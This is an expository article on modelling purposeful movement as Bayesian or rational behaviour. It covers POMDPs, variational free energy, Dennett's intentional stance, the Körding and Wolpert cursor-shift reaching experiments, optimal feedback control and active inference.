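# Modelling purposeful bodily action as Bayesian or ideally rational behaviour

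## The rational-agent model and the question of what counts as an agent

A rational-agent model explains a body's behaviour by attributing to it beliefs about its surroundings, a goal, and a tendency to choose the action that best serves the goal given those beliefs. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists all use such models, and the mathematics is mostly probability theory. Researchers have fitted them to people reaching for targets and to animals in mazes, which almost everyone accepts as agents. They have also applied them to a bacterium and to the governor of a steam engine, though many people doubt that these are agents. It is still disputed whether a formalism that describes accepted agents can also be used to determine which things are agents.

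When a woman at a table reaches for a cup of coffee, we can describe her action in two compatible ways. In mechanical terms, motor neurons fire and make muscles in her shoulder and forearm contract, which turns her joints and moves her hand to the handle. In terms of belief and desire, she reaches for the cup because she wants coffee and believes there is some in it. With enough measurements, we can use the mechanical description to work out the position of her hand at every instant. The belief-desire description needs no muscle measurements, but we can still use it to make a good guess about what she will do if somebody slides the cup to the far end of the table.

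### Beliefs, preferences and policies

Suppose that the cup is opaque and she does not know whether it is full. A modeller calls the unknown fact a hidden state, s, and whatever her senses deliver an observation, o. What links them is a generative model, which Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, describes as a recipe for producing observations from hidden states. It consists of a prior, p(s), the probability of each state before the observation arrives, and a likelihood, p(o|s), the probability of the observation if the state is s. Bayes' rule runs the recipe backwards and gives the posterior, the probability of each state once the observation is in:

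p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

Here p(o) is the overall probability of the observation, the sum of p(o|s) p(s) over all states. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.3 that the cup is full, and then feels that it is warm. A full cup feels warm with probability 0.8, and an empty one with probability 0.1. The overall probability of warmth is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, so the posterior probability that the cup is full is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77.

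To predict an action, the model needs a utility as well as beliefs. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the beliefs. Suppose snatching the cup has a utility of 2 if it is empty and −3 if it is full, because the coffee spills, and lifting it gently has a utility of 0 either way. Before she feels the warmth, snatching has an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so she should snatch. Afterwards, its expected utility is about −1.9, so she should lift gently.

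The classical reason to expect people's choices to maximise expected utility is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states it for preferences among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose that a person can compare any two lotteries, that her preferences never run in a circle, that tiny changes in probability never flip them abruptly, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion doesn't change her preference between them. Then there is a utility function whose expectation ranks the lotteries exactly as she does, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem concerns only the pattern of her preferences, whatever produces them, so she doesn't have to calculate anything for it to apply.

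Most behaviour is longer than one lift, and each action changes the situation for the next. The modeller then looks for a policy: a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, for every history of observations. The usual setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, carried over from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of observations. A function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, a function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o on arrival, and a reward R(s, a) plays the part of utility. The best policy earns the largest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Since the agent never sees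 the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability for each state, and updates it after every step:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / p(o | a, b)

The sum is over the old states s. This is Bayes' rule again, applied after updating the old belief to account for the action's effects.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate belief updating with four squares in a row. The third is the goal and looks different; the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. An agent that starts with equal belief in the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal should now hold beliefs of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45, from west to east. After a second eastward move with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Although the agent has seen only identical squares, it has good reason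 to think it is at the eastern end, because it would probably have reached the goal by now if it had started anywhere else. A correctly updated belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the present state. The framework also has no separate category for actions that gather information. If a robot stops to ask the way, the same calculation weighs the time lost against the knowledge gained.

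### Variational free energy

Bayes' rule is easy with two states and hopeless with very many. Computing p(o) means summing over every possible state of the world, and the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. One way round this is to pick an approximate belief q(s) from some manageable family and improve it step by step. The score to reduce is the variational free energy:

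F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The first expression uses only q and the joint probability p(o, s) = p(o|s) p(s), both of which are available. The second follows because p(o, s) also equals p(s|o) p(o), so the logarithm splits into two terms. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The free energy F is therefore an upper bound on −ln p(o), the surprise of the observation.

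In the kitchen example, warmth had a probability of 0.31, so its surprise is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. If the woman ignores the warmth and keeps her old belief of 0.3, the free energy F is about 1.68. If she updates to the posterior of 0.77, F falls to its minimum of 1.17. The difference of 0.51 is the divergence between her old belief and the posterior. For a given model and observation, updating her belief removes this divergence but doesn't change the surprise. To lower the surprise, she has to act to get different observations. This is the starting point of active inference, which holds that action and perception both reduce free energy.

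In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) prefer the term "surprisal" to "surprise" because the quantity measures how atypical an input is under a model, not how startled anyone is. They also warn, more importantly for the question of agency, that free energy cannot be measured directly in a brain, since it depends on interpreting brain variables as encoding probabilities. Two scientists who map the same neurons to different probabilities will compute different free energies, and no measurement can show which mapping is correct.

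Gershman shows that if q may be any distribution, minimising the free energy F gives the exact posterior, so the free-energy and Bayesian accounts of perception make identical predictions. Their predictions differ when q is restricted to a particular family of distributions. For example, if the approximation treats a person's height and weight as independent when they are correlated, the resulting beliefs will contain systematic errors that an experimenter can look for.

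### Dennett's stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is legitimate to explain a thing by its beliefs and desires. His first example was a chess-playing computer. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its moves from its physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but would take an enormous amount of work. Someone who takes the design stance predicts them from knowledge of the program, assuming that nothing breaks. An opponent at the board can do neither, but can take the intentional stance by assuming that the computer has certain information and the goal of winning, working out the most rational move, and expecting that one. The same approach predicts that a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese.

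In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic. The same person might take the intentional stance towards a computer when playing against it and the physical stance when repairing it. His definition of an intentional system did not imply that the computer really has beliefs. Dennett took a stronger position in *True Believers* (1981), holding that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense.

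In the same essay, Dennett raised the objection that even a lectern could count as a rational agent, since it stays where it is, as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He replied that we learn nothing from this, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit. With people and animals, treating them as rational agents gives predictions that we cannot in practice get any other way.

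Dennett argued that some real patterns in the world are visible only from the intentional stance. He imagined Martians who can compute the motion of every particle on Wall Street and so have no need of beliefs and desires. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss something if they did not see that countless other finger movements, by other people on other telephones, would have had the same effect on the market. On this view, we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Jonathan Bennett drew the line in a similar place in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiologist would probably find nothing that is common to all those episodes and absent from other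 behaviour. Describing them as "food-seeking" unites facts that a mechanistic account leaves unconnected, whereas it is much less clear that saying a thermostat wants the room at 65 degrees unites anything.

Dennett points out that a thermostat connected to other sensors and outputs could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is a stretch to call its state a belief about the room. As the device gains vision, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer interpretations of its states fit. This idea is helpful, but it makes being a believer a matter of degree and leaves open where to draw the line.

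### What a rational model can claim

The same equations can carry three quite different claims, and authors do not always make clear which one they intend.

The most ambitious claim is that something in the woman's nervous system represents probabilities and combines them by Bayes' rule or an approximation to it. Burnston, in *Bayes, Predictive Processing, and the Cognitive Architecture of Motor Control*, attributes a claim this strong to proponents of Bayesian theories of cognition, who hold that all perceptual and cognitive processes are fundamentally Bayesian inference. A more modest claim is that she behaves as if she did the computation. Gershman describes the Bayesian brain hypothesis this way, noting that the internal model may not be explicit anywhere in the brain. The most modest claim is that the model is a useful tool for the scientist. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning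 always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths. This advice helped protect a water pump, and using it doesn't require believing that lightning has a mind.

These claims are tested by different evidence. If the woman regularly snatches warm cups, and there is no sign that she enjoys spilling coffee, that counts against the as-if claim. It is a weaker reason to give up the model as a tool, since a scientist can keep using it until a better predictor turns up. Good choices alone can't show that she computes in the Bayesian way, because every algorithm that arrives at the exact posterior predicts the same behaviour. Characteristic errors of approximation would help to show it, as would recordings from the brain.

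*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, for anyone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it really is an intentional agent. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) resists this inference because predicting data from the intentional stance is different from finding the causal mechanism. That objection is decisive against anyone who infers a mechanism from good predictions, but it has less force against Dennett, who did not think that being a believer consisted in having a particular mechanism.

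### Modelling an agent and defining agency

The kitchen example was straightforward because the modeller had already made several choices that Bayes' rule does not supply. The modeller took the boundary between the woman and the table for granted, specified two hidden states and a list of possible actions, and based the utilities on the common knowledge that people dislike spilling coffee. Even the boundary has to be chosen. Buckley and colleagues draw the line between brain and environment by function, so it may lie at the sensory and motor surfaces rather than at the skull, and the rest of the body counts as environment.

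The choice of goal matters because behaviour does not determine it. The gentle lift was optimal for someone who thinks the cup is probably full and rates a spill at −3, but it is equally optimal for someone who never noticed the warmth, still puts the chance of a full cup at 0.3, and rates a spill at −10. Levine points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model of the world with a goal. The modeller can rule out most of these pairings for a person, from general knowledge or by asking her, but has no such knowledge to use for a steam engine.

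A definition of agency has to say which systems qualify, so it cannot assume an agent at the start. Existing definitions disagree widely. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reports proposals under which a thermostat, or even a traumatic memory that sustains itself in the brain, is an agent. The paper itself adopts a far more demanding definition, which requires the capacity to model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the best. Barandiaran's 2009 definition requires individuality, an asymmetry between the system and its surroundings in how far each drives their interaction, and norms that the system itself sets. These three requirements closely match what the modeller of the reach supplied by hand, namely the boundary, the division into actions and observations, and the utilities.

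More formal proposals do not fully escape this difficulty. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give an exact definition of a rational agent with beliefs and goals, but they acknowledge that it starts from a machine whose inputs and outputs are already separate from the rest of the world. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study what it takes to treat a system as if it were an agent. They prove that in their framework every system, not just the lectern, has some description in terms of beliefs and goals, even if only a trivial one.

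For each of the cases that follow, it helps to ask what the modeller supplied in advance and what observation could have counted against the model. An observer who says that a thermostat wants a warm room, for example, has supplied the goal, probably by looking at the dial. Levine suggests testing this description by wiring the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The room cools, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, and the room gets colder still, which is not what we would expect of something that wants warmth. A defender can always reply that the thermostat still believes it has a heater. That may be true, but the defender then needs to explain what the thermostat would have to do for the description to be wrong.

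## People reaching for a target under uncertainty

Reaching suits the rational-agent model because an experimenter can tell a person what to aim for and, by showing a cursor in place of her hand, control what she can learn. Körding and Wolpert (2004) used such a cursor in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* to test whether people weigh what they see against what they have learned to expect, as Bayes' rule requires.

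### A cursor with a hidden shift

Ten people moved their right index finger 20 cm across a table towards a target, without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger, but it vanished as soon as the finger started moving, and the computer shifted it to the right. The shift varied from trial to trial, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. To put the cursor on the target, people had to end with their finger the same distance to the left of the target.

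Halfway to the target, the cursor usually reappeared for a tenth of a second. On half the trials it was a small, sharp sphere. The other trials were split equally between a cloud of 25 faint spheres, a cloud twice as wide, and no cursor at all. People saw where they had finished only on the trials with the sharp cursor. Each person made 2,000 reaches, and Körding and Wolpert analysed the last 1,000. Nobody reported noticing the shift.

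People who simply trusted their eyes would correct for the whole shift they saw. Blur would scatter their endpoints without moving the average. People who had learned a fixed rule for turning a sighting into a correction could have learned it only from the sharp trials, so they would apply the same rule to the clouds. Bayesian reachers would rely more on the learned average as the blur increased. For Gaussian distributions, their best estimate of the shift is a weighted average:

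estimate = w × prior mean + (1 − w) × sensed shift, where w = σs² / (σs² + σp²)

Here σp is the standard deviation of the prior and σs that of the sensory error. Suppose that someone senses a shift of 2 cm. If σs is 0.5 cm, then w is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 and the best estimate is 1.5 cm. If σs is 1 cm, then w is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 and the best estimate falls to 1.2 cm. The best estimate is below 2 cm because the sensed shift could be a true shift of 1.8 cm that looks too big or one of 2.2 cm that looks too small, and shifts of 1.8 cm are more common. When σp and σs are equal, combining the prior with what is seen halves the average squared error of relying on sight alone.

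Without feedback, people pointed on average 0.97 cm to the left of the target, almost exactly the mean shift. On the other trials, the weight w is the share of each extra centimetre of shift that people left uncorrected. Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, recalculated this share from the original data. It was 0.33 for the sharp cursor, 0.58 for the small cloud, 0.69 for the large cloud and 1.02 with no feedback. The Bayesian model predicts this steady rise, and neither rival can explain it.

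Six new people then faced shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart. A Bayesian reacher who sees a shift slightly to the right of the midpoint should infer that it belongs to the right-hand cluster and correct for more than she saw. If she sees a shift beyond that cluster, she should correct for less. People's errors followed this curved pattern, and the best-fitting model put the clusters 4.8 cm apart.

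The experimenters imposed the prior, so they could not adjust it afterwards to fit the results. But they assumed that sensory noise was Gaussian and that participants aimed to minimise squared error, and they inferred σs from the same reaches that the model was meant to explain. The model therefore predicted that w would rise with blur, but not by how much. Körding and Wolpert acknowledged that a quantitative test of optimality would need a separate measure of sensory uncertainty.

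Duffy and colleagues deny that the data support Bayesian learning. They related the final cursor position implied by the halfway sighting to where that sighting had appeared. The slope rose from 0.32 for the sharp cursor to 0.48 for the large cloud, and they concluded that people were more sensitive to blurrier feedback. This seems to be a misreading. Someone who corrected fully for what she saw would have a slope of zero, so a larger slope most naturally means that she corrected less, as Körding and Wolpert had said. But Duffy and colleagues report the same conclusion when they use finger position as the outcome, which is harder to explain this way.

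Their evidence of a recency bias is stronger. On trials without feedback, people moved about 0.29 cm further left for each extra centimetre in the last shift they had seen, so they had not settled on a fixed average. They weren't just copying the last shift either, because copying would give a slope of 1, and the fitted line includes a constant correction of about 0.69 cm. *Interlimb Generalization of Learned Bayesian Visuomotor Prior Occurs in Extrinsic Coordinates*, a later experiment with the same mean shift, found a less exact match. Without feedback, people ended up an average of 1.51 cm to the left, or 1.16 cm after allowing for the bias that two of them had at baseline.

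### Correcting only the errors that matter

Körding and Wolpert's model covers a single estimate, but a reach unfolds over most of a second and can go wrong throughout. Older theories held that the brain plans one path for the hand and then tries to follow it. This makes it hard to explain why people hit their targets reliably while hardly ever repeating a movement in detail. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002), proposed instead that the motor system approximates optimal feedback control, which has no planned path. In the simplest version:

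- The body changes according to x′ = Ax + Bu + noise, where x is its state (positions, velocities and forces) and u is the motor command. Larger commands bring more noise.
- The senses deliver y = Hx + noise.
- Each moment costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets how much each departure from the goal matters, and R sets the price of effort.
- The command is u = −Lx̂, where x̂ is the current estimate of the state and L is the set of gains that makes the expected total cost as low as possible.

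This is a POMDP with continuous states, and with costs in place of rewards. At each step, the controller predicts the next state and then adjusts the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the expected and actual sensations. This is the same kind of weighted average as in the cursor experiment. (Friston's rival account, the subject of the next section, replaces motor commands with predictions.)

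Todorov and Jordan showed that an optimal controller corrects only those deviations that raise the expected cost of the rest of the movement. Correcting a harmless deviation would take effort and add noise for no benefit. In one simulation, two points started 20 cm apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. They always stopped close together, but the meeting place varied considerably from trial to trial.

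Liu and Todorov, in *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control* (2007), studied why people don't fully correct for a target that jumps late in a reach. Their optimal feedback control model implied that, besides lack of time, a trade-off between reaching the new position and coming to a stable stop limits the correction. It therefore predicted that people would correct more fully in the same time if they didn't have to stop gently. Eight people reached around an obstacle to a board, held by a robot arm, that sometimes jumped 9 cm sideways. They had to touch the board softly in one session and could hit it hard in the other. As predicted, their corrections were more accurate when they could hit it hard. Liu and Todorov also found that when the target was elongated, the spread of endpoints matched its shape and people made little effort to correct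 errors along its length.

*Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching* supports the division between estimation and control. People's corrections depended on how uncertain their vision was, and were stronger when they moved fast. In the paper's model, visual uncertainty affected the state estimate and speed affected the control gains.

### Different beliefs, same movement

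Different pairings of belief and cost can produce the same reach, as with the gentle lift of the coffee cup. Suppose two people in the cursor experiment both have a σs of 0.5 cm. Ann expects an average shift of 1 cm and wants the cursor on the target. Beth expects an average shift of zero but wants the cursor to land half a centimetre to the left of the target. When both sense a shift of 2 cm, Ann corrects by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 cm. Beth estimates the shift at 1 cm and adds her half centimetre, so she also corrects by 1.5 cm. Their corrections will match for any shift they sense, so an experimenter could not tell them apart however many trials they ran at this level of blur.

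Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, describe the general problem that different combinations of prior and loss can predict the same response. The best response minimises expected loss, which sums prior × likelihood × loss over all possible states. If a modeller doubles the prior probability of some states relative to the others and halves the loss for errors in those states, the best response stays the same. Roboticists meet a similar ambiguity when they infer rewards from behaviour.

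More blur would distinguish Ann from Beth. At a σs of 1 cm, Ann corrects by 1.2 cm and Beth by only 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.9 cm. Körding and Wolpert's results across several levels of blur are therefore evidence against Beth's combination, provided that people's priors and costs stay the same as the blur changes. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) confirmed in simulations that varying the uncertainty helps. With 45 trials at each of two levels of sensory uncertainty, they recovered both the prior mean and the cost of effort with good precision. With 90 trials at one level, the estimates were less certain, and the effects of the prior and the cost were harder to tell apart. In real data from a task in which people produced a given force, different assumed cost functions led to very different conclusions about one person's prior.

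The complete-class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, raises a broader difficulty. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Wald showed that, under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules. With finitely many states, the argument is geometric. Each rule has a list of average losses, one per state, and the lists for all rules and random mixtures of rules form a convex set. An admissible rule lies on the lower boundary of this set, where a plane can touch the set without cutting through it. The coefficients of that plane, rescaled to sum to one, give a prior for which the rule is optimal.

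Trusting one's eyes completely is a limiting case of Bayesian estimation, because the estimate approaches the sensed shift as σp grows without bound. By rejecting this hypothesis, Körding and Wolpert showed that people had learned something about the distribution, but not that they were Bayesian. Their case against the fixed rule is stronger evidence for the Bayesian model, since no single prior makes the same partial correction optimal at every level of blur. Behaviour can therefore still fail the test, but the theorem also means that finding some prior to fit a sensible-looking response is weak evidence that people are Bayesian.

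### Can a Bayesian explanation fail?

In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that many Bayesian models are too flexible to be falsified, because researchers choose the parameters after seeing the data instead of making risky predictions. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, repeats this criticism and adds that defenders shift between treating Bayesian inference as a mechanism and as a metaphor. A defender could easily explain the recency bias after the fact by saying that people gave extra weight to the latest shift because they suspected the average was drifting, which would be perfectly rational. But this explanation adds nothing without independent evidence that people suspected a drift.

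The best way to constrain a Bayesian model is to measure a prior in one task and use it, without further adjustment, to predict behaviour in another. Acerbi and colleagues list this test, known as Bayesian transfer, among the ways to constrain a model. As its title indicates, *Interlimb Generalization* found that a prior learned with one arm carried over to the other. Transfer has limits, though. *Concomitant motor responses facilitate the acquisition of multiple prior distributions* describes earlier work by Roach and colleagues, in which people had to learn two distributions of durations. When they answered both with a keypress, they at first learned a single blended prior and took about a thousand trials to separate the two. When they pressed a key for one and spoke for the other, they learned two priors quickly. The simplest Bayesian account describes a prior as an all-purpose belief,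 which does not quite fit a prior that depends on how someone responds.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested whether people learn priors and costs separately by switching them between two combinations of prior and cost that called for exactly the same responses. Someone who has learned by trial and error which responses work has no reason to change after the switch, but someone who keeps separate models of the prior and the costs has to relearn both, and her responses may shift while she does so. The results supported Bayesian learning in a task about timing intervals, but not in one where people had to adapt to a rotation of their visual feedback. Researchers had previously explained both tasks in Bayesian terms, so the second result is good evidence that such explanations can fail.

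### Bayesian in some respects

Recent work suggests that people's priors match the standard assumptions better than their cost functions do. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, reanalysed a range of published experiments and found that asymmetric cost functions, most of which included a penalty for effort, always fitted better than squared error. In most tasks, people's priors were close to the true distributions. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the weights on smoothness and effort vary during a single reach. This reproduced people's movements much more accurately than fixed weights did, although the extra freedom would improve the fit even if people's priorities never changed.

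Studies of learning give mixed support for Bayesian models. *Hidden State Inference or Continuous Belief Updating during a Dynamic Visuomotor Skill* found that Bayesian models better explained how people's eye movements changed as they learned which colours of ball bounced more. *Perceptual sensitivity supports online control, while perceptual prediction errors drive motor memory* studied people adapting their walking. Bayesian integration predicts that keener perception will be related both to people's early corrections and to how far they update their internal models of the movement, but the study found a relationship only with the early corrections.

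*Selective encoding of priors for flexible categorization but not Bayesian inference* found visual responses in the frontal eye field, a brain area that helps control eye movements, that did not match the predictions for an ideal Bayesian observer, even in a task where behaviour matched them.

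## An arm movement explained as a prediction that makes itself true

In the optimal-control account of reaching, the nervous system estimates where the arm is and works out a command to move it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues have proposed a theory without motor commands, in which the brain predicts what the arm would feel like if it were already moving as intended, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction comes true. The philosopher Andy Clark made this idea part of a general theory of the mind, known as predictive processing, in the article *Whatever next?* (2013) and the book *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016).

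### Predictions and errors

Clark describes the brain as a hierarchy in which each level continually predicts the activity of the level below. Signals travelling upwards carry prediction errors, the differences between predicted and actual activity, which correct the predictions. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, give the example of reading: the meaning of a phrase predicts certain words, the words predict letters, and the letters predict lines and edges on the page.

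How much an error changes a prediction depends on the error's precision, the inverse of its variance. Wiese uses this to explain the rubber-hand illusion in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*. An experimenter strokes a rubber hand that a person can see while stroking the person's own hidden hand in the same rhythm. Many people come to feel that their hand is where the rubber one is. The matching strokes suggest a single cause, but sight and the felt position of the hand indicate different locations. Because the brain expects sight to be more precise, it adjusts the felt position to fit what the person sees.

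In active inference, action can also reduce prediction error, by changing the sensory input instead of the prediction. In a passage quoted in Vance's *Action Prevents Error* (2017), Clark calls motor control "in a certain sense, subjunctive", because the brain predicts the sensations of a movement that is not yet happening. In the nineteenth century, William James similarly held that the idea of a movement's sensory effects brings the movement about. Parr, Ramstead and Friston, in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, mention Ouija boards, where a strong expectation that the pointer will move may be enough to make people push it. This leaves the puzzle of why people can usually imagine a movement without making it.

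### From an intention to a muscle

Suppose the woman in the kitchen decides to reach for her cup. According to Adams and colleagues, the higher levels of her motor system predict the path of her hand. Lower levels turn this into predictions about proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement. These predictions travel down to the spinal cord, where they meet signals from stretch sensors in her muscles. Her arm is still at rest, so the signals do not match the predictions. The mismatch excites the alpha motor neurons, the cells that make muscles contract, and her arm moves. As it moves, the signals come closer to the predicted ones.

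The knee-jerk reflex uses the same kind of circuit. A doctor's hammer stretches the tendon, the sensors signal a length that differs from the prediction, and the muscle contracts. Parr and colleagues describe the prediction as the set point of a feedback loop. If they are right, the brain moves an arm by changing the set point, much as someone warms a room by turning up the thermostat.

Adams and colleagues offer mainly anatomical evidence. In the visual system, connections running up the hierarchy strongly drive their targets, while those running down mostly modulate them. If the motor cortex sent commands, its descending connections should drive their targets. Adams and colleagues argue that they look more like the modulating connections in vision, since they start in the deep layers of the cortex, spread widely and act on cells with NMDA receptors. The motor cortex also has few cells in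 the layer that receives ascending signals elsewhere in the cortex, which makes sense if spinal reflexes have already removed most of the errors. The theory explains these features, but Adams and colleagues already knew about them, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

### An arm with one joint

The equations are easiest to follow for a single joint. Let y be the angle that the senses report, μ the angle that the brain believes in, and η the angle that it expects because the person intends to move there. If both kinds of error are Gaussian and we represent the belief by its best estimate, the variational free energy becomes, apart from constants:

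F = ½πy(y − μ)² + ½πp(μ − η)²

The first term is large when the belief fits the senses badly, and the second when it departs from the expectation. The precisions πy and πp set how much each mismatch counts. Perception lowers F by changing the belief at the rate

dμ/dt = −∂F/∂μ = πy(y − μ) − πp(μ − η)

so the belief comes to rest where the two terms cancel:

μ = (πy y + πp η) / (πy + πp)

This is the weighted average that Körding and Wolpert tested with their shifted cursor, except that η is now a goal instead of something learned from past trials. Action affects F only through y. If one unit of action turns the joint by one unit, then action changes at the rate

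da/dt = −∂F/∂a = πy(μ − y)

Suppose that the arm is at y = 0, the expected angle is η = 1 and both precisions are 1. If the belief starts at 1, F is 0.5. Revising the belief to 0.5 lowers F to 0.25, which is as far as perception alone can take it. Movement can remove the rest, because F is zero once the sensed, believed and expected angles are all 1. Other precisions give other beliefs before the movement starts:

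| πy (senses) | πp (expectation) | Belief μ before movement | Push on the arm, πy(μ − y) | Push if the reflex has its own gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The brain keeps most of its expectation of movement when the senses are imprecise, but concludes that the arm has hardly moved when they are precise. This is the usual explanation of why the brain has to give less weight to sensory evidence before a movement can start. It would also solve the puzzle about imagined movements, which stay imaginary as long as the brain does not adjust the precisions for action.

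However, the simple equations don't quite support this explanation, because πy also multiplies the push on the arm. The push is 0.8 in both unequal cases, and lowering πy while leaving πp alone always weakens it. A distinction Wiese draws in a note repairs the argument. Errors that ascend to the brain revise the belief, while errors sent to the muscles drive the reflex. Movement requires turning down only the ascending errors. If the reflex has its own fixed gain of 1, the push is 0.2 with precise senses and 0.8 with imprecise ones, as the explanation requires.

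Even then, the arm always reaches the expected angle eventually, because that is the only angle at which it can come to rest. The precisions affect only how fast it gets there. The arm stays almost still only if something else happens, such as the intention fading before the arm has moved far.

### Sensory attenuation and force matching

In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (2013), Brown, Adams and colleagues simulated an agent with a brief intention of this kind. The agent expected to produce a force for a moment, and the precision of its senses fell as the expected force rose. The agent produced the force when precision fell steeply, but when it fell only a little, the evidence that nothing was happening outweighed the expectation and the agent hardly moved. Over a range of settings, the movement was about half its maximum size when the senses and the expectation were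 equally precise. Brown and colleagues compare the failure to move with Parkinson's disease, and with athletes who "choke" when they pay too much attention to their own movements.

Brown and colleagues also apply the model to force matching. In a 2003 experiment by Shergill and colleagues, people felt a reference force and then tried to reproduce it. When they pressed on themselves with a finger, they pressed too hard. When they used a joystick to control a robot that did the pressing, they were more accurate. This dulling of self-produced sensations is usually called sensory attenuation. Brown and colleagues assume that the strength people report is the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. Reducing sensory precision widens the interval and brings its lower end down, so people press harder to be confident they have matched the reference. The simulation reproduced the experimental results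 almost exactly.

The established explanation is that the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict its sensory effects and subtracts them, so predictable sensations feel weaker. Brown and colleagues object that this copy could not predict touches an experimenter applies, yet people also become less sensitive to those during a movement and up to 400 milliseconds before it. Wiese adds evidence from tickling. Blakemore and colleagues found in 1999 that people could tickle themselves better when a robot delayed or distorted their strokes, as we would expect if the brain subtracts the effects it predicts. But in a 2015 study by Van Doorn and colleagues, distortions that people didn't notice made no difference.

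These results are a problem for the subtraction account, but they support active inference only indirectly. They show that people's senses are duller when they move, but not that the dulling allows them to move. People with schizophrenia match forces more accurately than other people, so they seem to have less attenuation, yet they can move. Brown and colleagues reply that greater precision in their expectations could compensate. The simulated agent then wrongly infers that an outside force is opposing it, which resembles the delusion that someone else is controlling one's actions. But if defenders of the theory can assume that expectations are more precise whenever sensory precision fails to fall, the theory is hard to refute without measuring both. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on how sensory precision affects perceived intensity.

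### Active inference without costs or commands

Optimal feedback control relies on costs and motor commands, and a copy of each command helps the controller predict what the body will feel. *Embodied skillful performance* explains that active inference replaces both the costs and the commands with prior beliefs about sensations, which leaves no commands to copy. Parr and colleagues regard this as a simplification because the brain needs only a forward model, which predicts sensations from their causes. Reflexes replace the inverse model that would otherwise work out the command for a desired result.

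But some of the difficulty returns in the choice of which deviations to correct. Todorov and Jordan's controller left uncorrected the deviations that were harmless according to its costs. A reflex that enforces one predicted path would correct the harmless deviations too. The modeller can prevent this by giving the harmless directions a low precision, but then has to specify by hand what the optimal controller derived from the task.

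Slow nerves are another problem for a theory that relies on feedback. Perrinet, Adams and Friston (2016), in *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays*, point out that visual signals take about 50 milliseconds to reach the brain areas that detect motion. In that time, a tennis ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves a metre. They propose that the brain represents a target's velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives as well as its position, and uses these to extrapolate over the delay. This let a simulated eye follow a moving target despite delays in both sensing and moving.

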